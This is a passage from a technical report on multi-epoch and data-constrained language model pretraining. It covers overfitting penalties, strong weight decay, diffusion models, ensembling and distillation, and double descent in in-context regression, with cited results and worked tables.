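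The correction for parameters is less well supported than the one for data. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, note that the 2023 team had fitted the rest of the formula to runs by Hoffmann and colleagues instead of its own. With that fit, the formula explained only 71% of the variation in loss among the team's own single-pass runs. Refitting it to those runs raised the figure to 99% and almost eliminated the decay in the value of extra parameters.

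### Loss that rises instead of levelling off

In the 2023 formula, further passes over the data can become worthless but never harmful. In the actual runs, however, too many passes did raise the loss. On 100 million unique tokens, the lowest losses came from models trained for roughly 20 to 60 epochs, with 20 to 60 times the compute-optimal number of parameters. Adding more epochs or more parameters beyond that raised the loss. The researchers fitted their formula to 182 runs, leaving out most of those where the extra epochs or parameters did harm, whereas an alternative formula that allowed for harm was fitted to 296. They reasoned that nobody needs to predict the rise accurately, because a developer can avoid it by stopping earlier or using a smaller model.

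Other groups have since studied the rise directly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the test loss could go if they trained on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the test loss of a model with 300 million parameters eventually rose as they added epochs. Even when they chose the best learning rate and number of epochs for each model size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

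Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model for 100 epochs on 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the compute-optimal amount. Test loss reached its minimum of 4.015 nats at epoch 16, then rose for the rest of the run and ended well above its level after one epoch.

Altering the training text delayed the rise. When Chen and colleagues replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones, while still training the model to predict the original text, the minimum fell to 3.841 and came at epoch 28. Their best combination of alterations reached 3.805 by replacing a smaller share of tokens, presenting some of the text backwards and sometimes training the model to predict a token further ahead than the next. All the runs eventually overfitted.

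The turning point seems to depend heavily on training settings, so an epoch count from one study is a poor guide to another. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a model with 146 million parameters did best after 59 epochs on 100 million tokens. The model of Chen and colleagues was almost the same size and had a quarter less text, yet its loss reached the turning point at epoch 16. One difference is that the 2023 team trained a separate model for each number of epochs and lowered its learning rate towards the end, while Chen and colleagues measured loss when the learning rate was still constant.

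Lovelace and colleagues built the rise into a new formula. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. Their formula counts repeated tokens as fully fresh and then adds a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is

P · R · N/U,

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant, 0.023 at the usual weight decay. Larger models, smaller corpora and more passes all increase the penalty. This version explained 95% of the variation in loss among their multi-epoch runs, compared with 58% for the decay formula.

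A version with four fitted constants explained over 99%. The table shows this version worked out for a model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million unique tokens. The data term is the part of the loss due to limited training.

| Epochs | Data term (nats) | Overfitting penalty (nats) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
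| 12 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

The best result comes at about eight epochs. After that, each pass raises the penalty more than it lowers the data term. Even after 16 epochs, the model is far better than after one.

In this version, the penalty grows as R^1.675, so each pass does more damage than the one before. This steep growth may be specific to these runs. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the same formula to the 2023 team's runs, which went up to 64 epochs, the exponent was 1.04, so damage grew almost in proportion to the number of passes. The formula still fitted those runs better than the decay formula did.

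Because the penalty only grows, the formula can't produce a second descent over training time. Lovelace and colleagues list this among its limitations, and 16 epochs would probably have been too few to see a second descent.

### Weight decay at thirty times the usual strength

Kim and colleagues removed the rise in loss with model size by finding the best combination of weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs for each model. The usual weight decay is 0.1, but the best value was 0.8 for the model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. The two smaller models did best with 16 epochs and the two larger ones with eight.

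With these settings, each larger model had a lower test loss than the last. The four results fit

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters. The tuned model with 300 million parameters reached 3.57 nats, whereas the best loss at the usual weight decay was 3.75 at any size. The 3.43 is an estimate for an infinitely large model and rests on only four sizes, although it moved by at most 0.02 when Kim and colleagues repeated the runs with different random seeds. They found the same steady improvement on corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens.

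Strong weight decay lowers loss only when the model repeats its data enough. Lovelace and colleagues compared settings of 0.1 and 1.0 and found that the stronger one cut the penalty constant P by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007, but raised the loss of single-pass models at every compute budget. On 250 million unique tokens, they predicted that the two settings would reach the same loss at about 3 × 10^18 operations. With about three times that compute, strong weight decay gave a loss 0.13 nats lower. Each setting used the model size and epoch count that the formula recommended for it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay.

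*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* gives a more direct comparison, training ordinary language models with a billion parameters for 96 epochs on a billion tokens. Removing weight decay made both test loss and benchmark scores much worse, which it did not do in the paper's single-pass runs.

However, when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, repeating the data helped but stronger weight decay did not. That model had already learned from a much larger corpus, so advice from training on a small corpus from scratch may not apply to it.

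### Models that fill in missing words

The models discussed so far are autoregressive: they predict each token from the ones before it. At each training step, a diffusion language model is instead given a passage with a random share of its tokens hidden, and it predicts the hidden tokens from those that remain on both sides. To write text, it starts with every position hidden and fills them in over several steps.

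Diffusion training varies the prediction problem when a passage is repeated. An autoregressive model predicts the next token from the same L beginnings each time it sees a passage of L tokens. A diffusion model predicts hidden tokens, and because there are 2^L ways to choose which tokens to hide, it may see the passage hundreds of times without facing exactly the same problem twice. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of model at a billion parameters, with 96 billion training tokens in every run, including repeats. A diffusion model with 0.5 billion unique tokens performed about as well as an autoregressive model with 1.5 billion.

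Diffusion models also overfit, but later. Ni and colleagues trained some for up to 1,000 epochs and found that test loss eventually rose, sooner for larger models and smaller corpora. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* fits a formula to about 23,000 results, which predicts that test loss starts to rise at around 260 epochs for a model with a billion parameters and a billion unique training tokens. The researchers caution that the formula tends to overestimate the best number of epochs.

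The same results include some double descent. For a fixed corpus, final test loss was U-shaped in model size, so the largest models did worse than medium-sized ones, but loss fell a second time in what the researchers call "a small subset of long-epoch runs". It isn't clear from this whether the second descent happened as models grew or as training continued. The researchers assumed a single descent when fitting their formula and cut off the second peak in these cases, so the formula provides no evidence about how common double descent is or when it occurs.

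This is also weaker evidence about ordinary language models than it may seem, because a diffusion model's test loss is an upper bound on the loss this report uses elsewhere, and randomly hiding tokens is a kind of regularisation. Still, if a second descent can occur despite that regularisation, it can probably occur in autoregressive models too.

### When test loss and benchmark scores disagree

A model can keep getting better at answering questions after its test loss starts to rise. Ni and colleagues trained an autoregressive model with a billion parameters for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. Its test loss began to rise partway through, but its accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks continued to improve.

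The reason is that these benchmarks compare the model's loss on each possible answer and pick the lowest. Suppose the loss on the correct answer rises from 2.0 to 2.5 nats during training, while the loss on a wrong answer rises from 2.3 to 3.2. The model has become worse at predicting both texts, but the gap in favor of the correct one has grown from 0.3 to 0.7 nats. Ni and colleagues found that their model's loss rose on both correct and incorrect answers while the gap between them continued to widen.

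They suggest that repetition makes the model overconfident. A model that gives the actual next token a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8 nats on that token, and a few such tokens can raise the average loss considerably. Many of these mistakes may not affect which answer the model ranks highest.

In *Dual-Objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) trained 470-million-parameter models on 32 billion tokens in total, varying how many times the text was repeated. Autoregressive models did not overfit with up to about 16 repetitions, but did with about 32 or more. With 128 repetitions of 250 million tokens, the autoregressive model's benchmark accuracy rose quickly and then collapsed, while a diffusion model trained on the same data learned more slowly and did not collapse.

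The two findings are compatible if accuracy falls some time after test loss starts to rise. Ni and colleagues saw accuracy fall when a billion-parameter model made 192 passes over 0.5 billion tokens. That is about half a unique token per parameter, as in Samuel and Charpentier's collapsed model. The model that continued to improve had 1.5 unique tokens per parameter and made 64 passes. Ni and colleagues also found that, for autoregressive models trained on a billion tokens repeated 96 times, increasing the size from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters lowered benchmark scores.

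In double descent, test loss can therefore peak without error peaking on every task. Nakkiran and colleagues mostly measured how often image classifiers gave the wrong answer, which overconfidence alone doesn't change. A language model's test loss could rise and fall with its confidence while how it ranked possible answers stayed much the same.

### Why is the second descent so rare?

The clearest example in an autoregressive model is still the second fall in loss after 200 epochs in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. Each point on the loss curves is a separately trained model, so the curves don't show loss rising and falling within one run. All the model sizes plotted got worse at 200 epochs, which makes a chance result unlikely. But a shared peak is a little odd for double descent, since larger models should fit the data in fewer passes and peak sooner. The paper may include too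 few epoch counts to show this difference.

Examples may be scarce partly because most experiments stop too early. Lovelace and colleagues stopped at 16 epochs, Chen and colleagues stopped their baseline at 100, and Samuel and Charpentier went no further than 128 repetitions, so none of them would have seen a second fall that begins after 200 epochs. Developers can also stop because of a small rise in validation loss, as *Galactica*'s did at the start of the fifth epoch. The 2023 team saw similar rises at the start of new epochs in its own large models, but they soon disappeared. The team suspects that *Galactica* would have improved with more training.

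It also matters whether a model has room to store its corpus. The 200 million tokens used by Kim and colleagues contain about 1.03 billion bits, at 3.57 nats per token. The corpus used by Chen and colleagues contains about 430 million bits, at 4.015 nats per token. The table compares these sizes with model capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter.

| Model | Unique tokens | Epochs | Corpus as a multiple of capacity |
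|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 150 million | 200 million | 16 | 1.9 |
| Kim and colleagues, 300 million | 200 million | 16 | 0.95 |
| Kim and colleagues, 600 million | 200 million | 8 | 0.48 |
| Kim and colleagues, 1.4 billion | 200 million | 8 | 0.20 |
| Chen and colleagues, 150 million | 75 million | 100 | 0.80 |

By this measure, the models of Kim and colleagues lie on both sides of the interpolation threshold, and the largest could store its corpus five times over. But the capacity figure comes from models trained on their data hundreds or thousands of times. A model can fit much less in eight or 16 passes, so the threshold for these runs is probably at a larger size, perhaps beyond all four models. If so, the poor result at 1.4 billion parameters with the usual weight decay could be the approach to a peak. It could equally be ordinary overfitting with no second descent. Only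 larger models or longer runs could show which.

Chen and colleagues trained their model for longer, but it had barely enough capacity for its corpus. Nakkiran and colleagues also saw no second descent over training time in image classifiers with barely enough capacity for their data, so the steady rise after epoch 16 is weak evidence about larger language models.

Regularisation is another explanation. Kim and colleagues connect their steady improvement with model size to regression theory, in which the best-tuned penalty removes the peak of double descent. Their results agree with that theory, but they never observed a second descent at the usual weight decay, so they may have removed a simple U-shape instead of a peak. Henighan and colleagues did observe full double descent in their toy network, where strong weight decay removed the peak.

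A direct test would be to train the 1.4-billion-parameter model on the same 200 million tokens for 500 epochs, keeping weight decay at 0.1 or below and recording both training and test loss. This would take about 8 × 10^20 operations, less than a tenth of what the 2023 team used for one of its largest runs. If test loss peaked as training loss approached zero and then fell, that would be a much clearer case of double descent than any so far.

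Such a result would matter more for theory than for training models. In the 2023 team's runs on 100 million tokens, the best models had trained for only about 20 to 60 epochs. Loss fell a second time after 200 epochs, but apparently never returned to its earlier minimum.

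## Why loss rises over many epochs, and what averaging models changes

In most of the multi-epoch runs, test loss rose while training loss continued to fall. Yang and colleagues argue that much of this late rise is error that varies between trained models. If so, averaging the predictions of several models should remove part of it.

### When test loss turns upward

Yang and colleagues trained models on fixed samples of FineWeb, with a constant learning rate and no weight decay. For a model with 85 million parameters (excluding token embeddings), the best number of epochs fell from about 14 on 10 million tokens to about 9 on 100 million. Model size had a larger effect. On 100 million tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 21 to 6 as models grew from 11 million to 680 million parameters.

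The trend with corpus size is a little surprising. In the simplest formula of Lovelace and colleagues, a larger corpus weakens the penalty for overfitting, so the best epoch count should rise. The number of updates may explain the difference. Fourteen passes over 10 million tokens take only about 1,100 updates, compared with 6,900 for nine passes over 100 million, so models trained on small corpora may have needed extra passes to learn the basics.

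Making models larger helped little, even when training was stopped at the best time. In the fits, a model ten times larger reduced the gap between the loss and its estimated floor by about 5%, while ten times as much text reduced it by about a third.

### A model with fixed features

To explain the rise, Yang and colleagues analyse a random-feature model. Each input has many underlying features, most of them faint, and the correct output is a weighted sum of them. The model sees only N fixed, random mixtures of these features, and training adjusts one weight for each mixture. Every epoch uses the same P training examples, in the same batches and order.

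When a batch returns in a later epoch, earlier updates have already adjusted the weights to fit it. The model's new error on the batch therefore depends on its old one, and further updates can keep pushing the weights towards accidental features of the same examples. The theory tracks how errors at different steps are correlated and how a small disturbance at one step affects later steps.

*Scaling Theory for SlowRunning* (2026), a related analysis presented at ICML, separates two effects. The randomness of individual batches adds variance within an epoch, while correlations between gradients in different epochs cause systematic overfitting.

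### The error that averaging removes

Suppose two models make errors e₁ and e₂ on the same input. Their average prediction has the error (e₁ + e₂)/2, and its square is

(e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂)/4.

Let C_self be the expected squared error of one model, and C_cross the expected product of two different models' errors. The expected loss of the pair is then half of C_self plus half of C_cross. For E models trained on the same data, the same calculation gives

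ensemble loss = C_cross + (C_self − C_cross)/E.

The difference C_self − C_cross is the variance between models, which here comes from their different random mixtures. Averaging E models divides this variance by E. Averaging can't reduce C_cross, which includes the errors all the models make because they share a dataset.

When N = P and the outputs contain no noise, C_self eventually grows as the square root of training time, while C_cross stays bounded. Yang and colleagues give explicit curves for a case in which the variance of the k-th feature falls as 1/k² and all features have coefficients of equal size in the target. The table gives values from these curves for one model and for four. Time is the learning rate times the number of updates, divided by P², and all losses are multiplied by P.

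| Training time | C_cross | One model (C_self) | Four models averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 4.35 | 5.61 | 4.66 |
| 0.25 | 3.20 | 5.00 | 3.65 |
| 0.77 | 2.78 | 5.43 | 3.44 |
| 4 | 2.54 | 7.90 | 3.88 |
| 16 | 2.49 | 12.87 | 5.08 |

At time 4, for example, the average of the four models has a loss of 2.54 + (7.90 − 2.54)/4 = 3.88. Averaging four models lowers the best loss by 31% and moves it from a time of about 0.24 to about 0.77, so it is worth training about three times as long. The four-model loss still rises eventually, and the loss cannot fall below 2.47 however many models are averaged.

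### Why the growth needs N = P

As in least squares, the extra loss comes from directions that the training examples barely cover. If the data provide evidence s about a direction, gradient descent takes time of about 1/s to fit it, and the square of the fitted weight is proportional to 1/s. The random mixtures also respond to combinations of features that never occurred in training, and large weights magnify those responses on new inputs. Each model has its own mixtures, so the resulting errors are unrelated between models and tend to cancel when averaged.

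At N = P, very small values of s are fairly common, with a density proportional to 1/√s near zero. By time τ, the model has fitted the directions with s above roughly 1/τ. Adding up their contributions gives

∫ (1/√s) · (1/s) ds, from 1/τ upwards, ≈ 2√τ.

The growth applies to the average over many possible datasets and mixtures. Any single run levels off eventually, but a few runs with extremely small values of s level off so late and so high that the average keeps rising.

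When N and P clearly differ, such weak directions almost never occur, and the average levels off too. Above the threshold, the variance left at the end of training is inversely proportional to N − P − 1. The next table uses the formulas for large P, again with losses multiplied by P.

| N/P | One model, fully trained | Four models, fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13.2 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 4.9 |
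| 0.9 | 27.4 | 8.7 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |
| 1.1 | 27.1 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

This is model-wise double descent, with a peak at the same threshold as in ordinary least squares. Averaging four models lowers the peak on both sides but doesn't remove it. Early stopping helps more than averaging at the threshold, where a single model can reach 5.0. A model half that size can't get below 7.4 however long it trains, so the larger model is better if training stops in time.

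In this theory, averaging models doesn't always beat training one larger model. Yang and colleagues prove that, in this example, averaging five or more models with N = P/2 can beat any single model with N between P/2 and P, no matter when its training stops. But in simulations that allowed sizes up to 16P, the largest single model beat ensembles of up to 32 models with N = P when the compute budget was large. Enlarging one model was also better on small budgets.

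### Averaging language models

Yang and colleagues then averaged the next-token scores, or logits, of several language models. They compared four models of 85 million parameters with one model twice as wide, with about 340 million. Both had the same compute budget, enough for 40 epochs on 100 million tokens. Averaging the four gave a test loss 0.16 nats lower than the single model's. Across six base sizes, four averaged models beat wider or deeper single ones by 0.12 to 0.20 nats.

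In a separate, more direct test of the explanation, the researchers trained 20 models on 20 million tokens and measured how the loss changed with E, the number of models averaged. The removable part of the loss shrank roughly as 1/E, as the theory predicts. During training, this part was nearly constant for the first 1,000 updates, or about six and a half epochs, and had grown about tenfold by epoch 40. This is good evidence that variance between models contributes to the late rise in loss. The variance may overlap with the overconfidence Ni and colleagues suspected, since averaging models that disagree also makes their mistakes less confident.

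Ensembles also reached their lowest loss later. According to the fitted trend, an ensemble of four models should train for about 1.5 times as many epochs as a single model, much less than the threefold increase in the worked example.

These single models had no weight decay, so they are a weak baseline. Kim and colleagues ran a harder test by tuning the weight decay of their single models. Averaging just three of their 300-million-parameter models brought the loss below 3.43 nats, their estimated limit for a single model of any size. As they added models, the loss approached an estimated 3.34 nats.

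Large ensembles did better when their members were trained for about twice as many epochs, and with half the weight decay, as was best for a model used alone. These settings lowered the estimated limit to 3.27. This fits the theory well, because averaging cancels some of the extra variance that comes from longer training and weaker regularisation. Letting both the size and the number of models grow gave an estimate of 3.17. That figure comes from extrapolating a curve through points that are themselves extrapolations, so it is much less certain than the measured losses.

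An ensemble of eight models needs eight times as much computation per prediction as a single model. Kim and colleagues avoided this by distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of existing ones. They generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, which had a loss of 3.32 nats, and trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original corpus. The new model had a loss of 3.36 nats, compared with 3.57 for the best model of its size trained on the corpus alone. Even when the teacher was a single model, the new model had a lower loss than its teacher.

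Averaging also helped when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Combined, eight copies trained for several epochs on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while one copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens with standard settings scored 39.2%.

### Many models from a few runs

Training every member of an ensemble from scratch takes a lot of compute. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) instead collected many models from each run. They trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of FineWeb and split each run into cycles of two epochs. The learning rate started high in every cycle, which moved the model away from its previous solution, and then fell so the model settled into a new one. They saved a snapshot at the end of each cycle.

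After a few cycles, each new snapshot also learns to match the predictions of the one before. Finally, a small held-out set determines how much weight each snapshot gets in the average. The chosen snapshots are often not the best individually, but they make different mistakes.

With two runs of 128 epochs each, this method reached a loss of 3.003 nats. Eight separate models trained for 32 epochs each, also 256 in total, reached 3.048. The snapshots matched the separate models' loss after about 56 epochs in total, or 67 when the average included only eight snapshots. Without the step in which snapshots learn from their predecessors, the final loss was 3.028, so this step accounts for more than half of the improvement over the separate models.

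The lowest loss required all 128 snapshots, which meant running 128 models for each prediction, although 16 snapshots did almost as well. The epoch counts also exclude the compute used to run the previous snapshot as a teacher.

Averaging separately trained models is a poor use of a small training budget. With four epochs in total, one model reached a loss of 3.365 nats, while averaging two models trained for two epochs apiece gave 3.501, and averaging four trained for one epoch apiece gave 3.687. The formula accounts for this, since models that have barely begun to learn share large errors. Mandal and colleagues got a lower loss, 3.326, by training one model for three epochs and averaging four snapshots from the fourth.

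### What the theory leaves open

The theory uses fixed random mixtures as features, but a transformer learns its features during training. The exact results also assume squared error, and the results for unlimited growth assume N = P, no noise and very small training steps. Language models use cross-entropy, for which Yang and colleagues derive only the 1/E effect of averaging at a given point in training. They say a quantitative link to transformers would have to relate N and P to the model's parameters and tokens.

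In the language-model runs, test loss rose in models across the whole range of sizes, so the runs don't show that the rise is specific to the threshold. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smallest model could store roughly a third of the information in the 100-million-token corpus, and the largest could store about five times as much as the corpus contains. This is consistent with the theory, in which loss can also rise away from the threshold before it levels off, but 40 epochs may be too few to tell whether a rise will level off or continue.

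The theory predicts that, at a fixed batch size and learning rate, the best number of epochs increases when N and P grow together. This seems to conflict with the FineWeb runs, where the best number fell as either the model or the corpus grew. The optimiser and learned features could explain the difference, but nobody has shown that they do.

Noise may matter more for text than the main results suggest. An extension of those results allows random errors in the training outputs. This noise adds its own square-root growth at N = P, and it matters relatively more as the dataset grows. Averaging models reduces the growing part, but models trained on the same noisy examples still share some of the error.

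The theory also doesn't explain the second fall in loss after 200 epochs in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. In the worked example, a single model's expected loss never falls again once it starts to rise.

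## Double descent in in-context learning

In-context learning, in which a model solves a new task from examples in its prompt, can produce two double descent curves. One plots error against the number of examples in the prompt for a single trained model. The other plots error against the number of prompts in the pretraining data, with a separate model trained for each point. Papers call both curves double descent, but only the second requires a model to fit its pretraining data.

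The evidence for both comes from small transformers that learn linear regression from their prompts. This task requires more than the copying that induction heads do. Statisticians know the best way to solve it, so researchers can check which method a model has learned.

### A peak over the number of examples

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on synthetic prompts instead of text. Each prompt contained example pairs of an input x, a list of 20 random numbers, and an output y, a weighted sum of those numbers. Every prompt had its own random weights, so the model had to infer them from the examples to predict the output for a new input. The outputs contained no noise.

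The trained model performed about as well as least squares. On a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1, its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The model could not have done this by recalling similar tasks from training, because even the best match among the 32 million sets of weights seen in training would have given an error of about 0.2.

Garg and colleagues then added noise to the outputs in the prompts, without retraining the model. The model's error showed double descent as the number of examples grew. Except on prompts with about 20 examples, it closely matched the error of least squares, which peaks when the number of examples equals the number of weights.

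The table gives the theoretical error of least squares in this setting, where the noise variance is a twentieth of the signal variance. The last column approximates the error of ridge regression with the best penalty. These values come from standard formulas and do not appear in the paper.

| Examples in the prompt | Least squares | Best-tuned ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
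| 15 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 18 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 20 | no finite average | 0.20 |
| 22 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With 15 examples, least squares has less than half the error of always answering zero, but with 18 it does no better than that. With 20, its average error is infinite, as it is at any interpolation threshold in least squares.

The transformer probably departs from least squares near 20 examples because it solves the equations only approximately, which can act as mild regularisation. Its error of 0.02 on noise-free prompts of that length supports this explanation, since exact least squares makes no error on them.

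The interpolation threshold in this experiment occurs within the prompt, where the model fits 20 weights as it reads while its own 9.5 million parameters stay fixed. The pretraining prompts were new at every step, but the one-pass argument does not rule out this peak because it concerns how closely a model fits its training data.

### Does training on noisy prompts remove the peak?

Garg and colleagues point out that ridge regression would work better on noisy prompts, but that training a model without noise does not encourage it to learn this method. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that transformers can implement it by constructing networks that approximate ridge regression in context, with least squares as the case of zero penalty.

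Trained models seem to learn whichever method suits their training prompts. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared a 16-layer transformer with several textbook methods on problems with eight weights. When trained without noise, the transformer made predictions that closely matched those of least squares. With fewer than eight examples, many sets of weights fit exactly, and its predictions matched those of the smallest set, which least squares uses by convention. When trained with noise, it matched ridge regression, and at each noise level tested, the best-matching penalty was the ideal one for that level.

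That ideal penalty is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the weights. Ridge regression with this penalty gives the best possible prediction on average, so an extra example can't raise its expected error. A model that matches its predictions at every prompt length should have no peak in expected error.

The comparison by Akyürek and colleagues on noisy data covers only prompts with fewer than eight examples, which is one side of the threshold. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) cover both sides in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They also used eight weights and noisy outputs, but with up to 16 examples per prompt. Models trained on enough different tasks came close to ridge regression on average over all these lengths. Neither team was looking for a peak, so we can only infer that it disappears from the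 match with ridge regression, though this inference is fairly safe.

The protection depends on the noise in training being similar to the noise in use. A model trained on slightly noisy prompts would learn a small penalty. If it then received much noisier prompts, some of the peak would probably return, because a penalty that is too weak lowers the peak without removing it.

Depth also affects which algorithm a model resembles. When Akyürek and colleagues trained smaller models without noise, one-layer models were closest to a single step of gradient descent, models with two to four layers to ridge regression, and models with eight or more layers to least squares.

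*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) gives a theoretical account of this for linear attention, a simplified form of attention. On inputs with no preferred direction, a trained model with L layers performs like L steps of gradient descent on the examples, with the best step size. Let α be the number of examples per input dimension. For noise-free prompts, the paper's formula gives an error of 1/(1 + α) with one layer. (The paper prints the square of this, which does not follow from the formula.) With unlimited depth, the error is 1 − α until α reaches 1, and zero after that. Depth therefore helps most near α = 1, where the error with one layer is 0.5.

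A short calculation shows what noise would do to the one-layer model. If the noise has variance r relative to the signal, it adds

r · α/(1 + α)²

to the error. This is never more than r/4, so at the noise level used by Garg and colleagues it adds at most 0.0125, and the total error falls steadily with more examples. One step of gradient descent can't fit the prompt closely enough to produce a peak. Deeper models are more accurate on clean prompts, but without noise in training they are also more exposed to the peak. When the training prompts do contain noise, Bordelon and colleagues find that the model learns a smaller step size, which regularises it.

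### How linear attention reduces to a regression

Lu and colleagues calculated how the error of a model with one layer of linear attention changes with the amount of pretraining data. The prompts again contain examples of a linear relationship, now with d input values, and the model has to predict the output for a final input, the query.

An ordinary attention head compares the query with every example, turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1 (a step called softmax), and uses them to average information from the examples. Linear attention leaves out the softmax. Its comparison between the query q and an example x_i is the number qᵀMx_i, where M is a d-by-d matrix of learned parameters. It multiplies each comparison by that example's output y_i and averages over the ℓ examples:

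prediction = (1/ℓ) · Σ (qᵀMx_i) · y_i = qᵀMs,

where s = (1/ℓ) · Σ y_i x_i.

The vector s summarises the examples. When the inputs have no preferred direction, s is a noisy estimate of the task's weights, up to a constant factor, so if M is a suitable multiple of the identity matrix, the prediction is roughly the query times those weights. For other inputs, M must also undo the correlations between input values.

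Written out in full, the prediction is a sum over all pairs of a query value and a summary value:

prediction = Σ M_ab · q_a · s_b.

The model applies a weight to each product q_a · s_b from the prompt, so this is ordinary linear regression with d² inputs. When d = 2, for example, there are four products and four weights. Lu and colleagues analyse a version with d more weights, for a term that uses the average squared output, making d² + d in all.

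In pretraining, each prompt has one correct answer, so it gives one equation for these weights. With n prompts and no regularisation, the model can fit all the answers exactly if n is at most about d². When d = 100, this threshold is about 10,000 prompts. The error goes to infinity at the threshold for the same reason as in any least-squares problem. It is proportional to 1/(1 − n/d²) just below the threshold and 1/(n/d² − 1) just above it.

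### Recovering the least-squares formula

The connection with least squares becomes exact when the prompts are very long and every prompt has a new task. With unlimited examples, the summary s has no sampling error, so the model receives the true weights of each task. It only has to learn to multiply each weight by the matching query value. The regression inputs are then products of independent random numbers, and in high dimensions they give the same error as ordinary random inputs.

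The error therefore follows the usual least-squares formula, with d² in place of d.

With a limited number of examples per prompt, Lu and colleagues' general formula is much longer. If there is no limit on the number of tasks, however, it simplifies to a close relative of the least-squares formula. Let t = n/d², let r be the noise variance when the signal has variance 1, let α again be the number of examples per dimension, and let

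u = α/(1 + α + r).

The error is then u(1 − t) + (1 + r − u)/(1 − t) below the threshold and (1 + r − u) · t/(t − 1) above it. In effect, u is the part of the signal the model can predict from the prompt. The rest acts as noise, even when the outputs are exact.

The table gives values for r = 0.01. A model that always answers zero has an error of 1.01.

| Pretraining prompts, n/d² | 1 example per dimension | 10 examples per dimension | Unlimited examples |
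|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 5.17 | 1.11 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | 5.64 | 1.12 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Short prompts make the peak much wider. With one example per dimension, the first descent disappears because the unpredictable part of the signal is slightly larger than the predictable part. Adding pretraining data then makes the model worse from the start, until the amount of data passes the threshold.

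Lu and colleagues say that parts of their derivation are not rigorous, but simulations with d = 100 agree well with it. When they added a ridge penalty during pretraining, stronger penalties lowered the peak. This penalty acts on the model's own parameters, whereas the one that Akyürek and colleagues inferred acts on the weights that a model estimates from its prompt, so regularising either set does not automatically regularise the other.

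### Tests with softmax attention

Lu and colleagues trained four less restricted networks to test whether the peak depends on the simplifications. One used linear attention with all its parameters, one used softmax attention alone, and the other two had two or three blocks that each combined softmax attention with an MLP. The team compared problems with 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. Each prompt had a new task and one example per dimension.

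Every network had a peak in test error at its interpolation threshold. Plotted against n/d², the error curves for the three dimensions roughly coincided. For full linear attention, the peak was very close to n = d² at the larger dimensions.

They also fitted a power law to the threshold's position. The exponents were 1.87 for full linear attention, 1.66 for softmax attention alone, and 2.13 and 2.08 for the networks with two and three blocks. If the threshold grows as d², going from 20 to 80 dimensions should require 16 times as many prompts. With an exponent of 1.66, it would require 10 times as many, so softmax attention alone matches d² growth only approximately.

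For the deeper networks, the result is weaker evidence about in-context learning than it might seem. Their layers widened in proportion to d, so their parameter counts also grew as d². In any network of this shape, a threshold proportional to the parameter count should scale in roughly the same way.

Training typically took 10,000 passes over a fixed set of prompts. Lu and colleagues note that large language models usually train on data that is almost all new, and they think this double descent is unlikely to occur in fully online training, where no example repeats. Their view agrees with the one-pass argument.

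The later theory by Bordelon and colleagues covers online training, with new prompts at every step. In the limit of very small steps, training directly follows the slope of the test loss, so the test loss can only fall. Their model also needs fewer prompts, in proportion to d instead of d², because each prompt has about d queries. The total number of answers is still proportional to d².

### From memorised tasks to new ones

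A pretraining set can contain millions of different prompts but only a few different tasks. Raventós and colleagues studied this by drawing each prompt's weights from a fixed list of tasks and sampling new inputs and noise for every prompt. They then tested whether the model could solve tasks that were not on the list.

They compared each model with two ideal methods. One is ridge regression, which works for any task. The other uses the list of training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to tasks that fit the examples better. This second method has the lowest possible error on prompts from the training tasks but does badly on new tasks.

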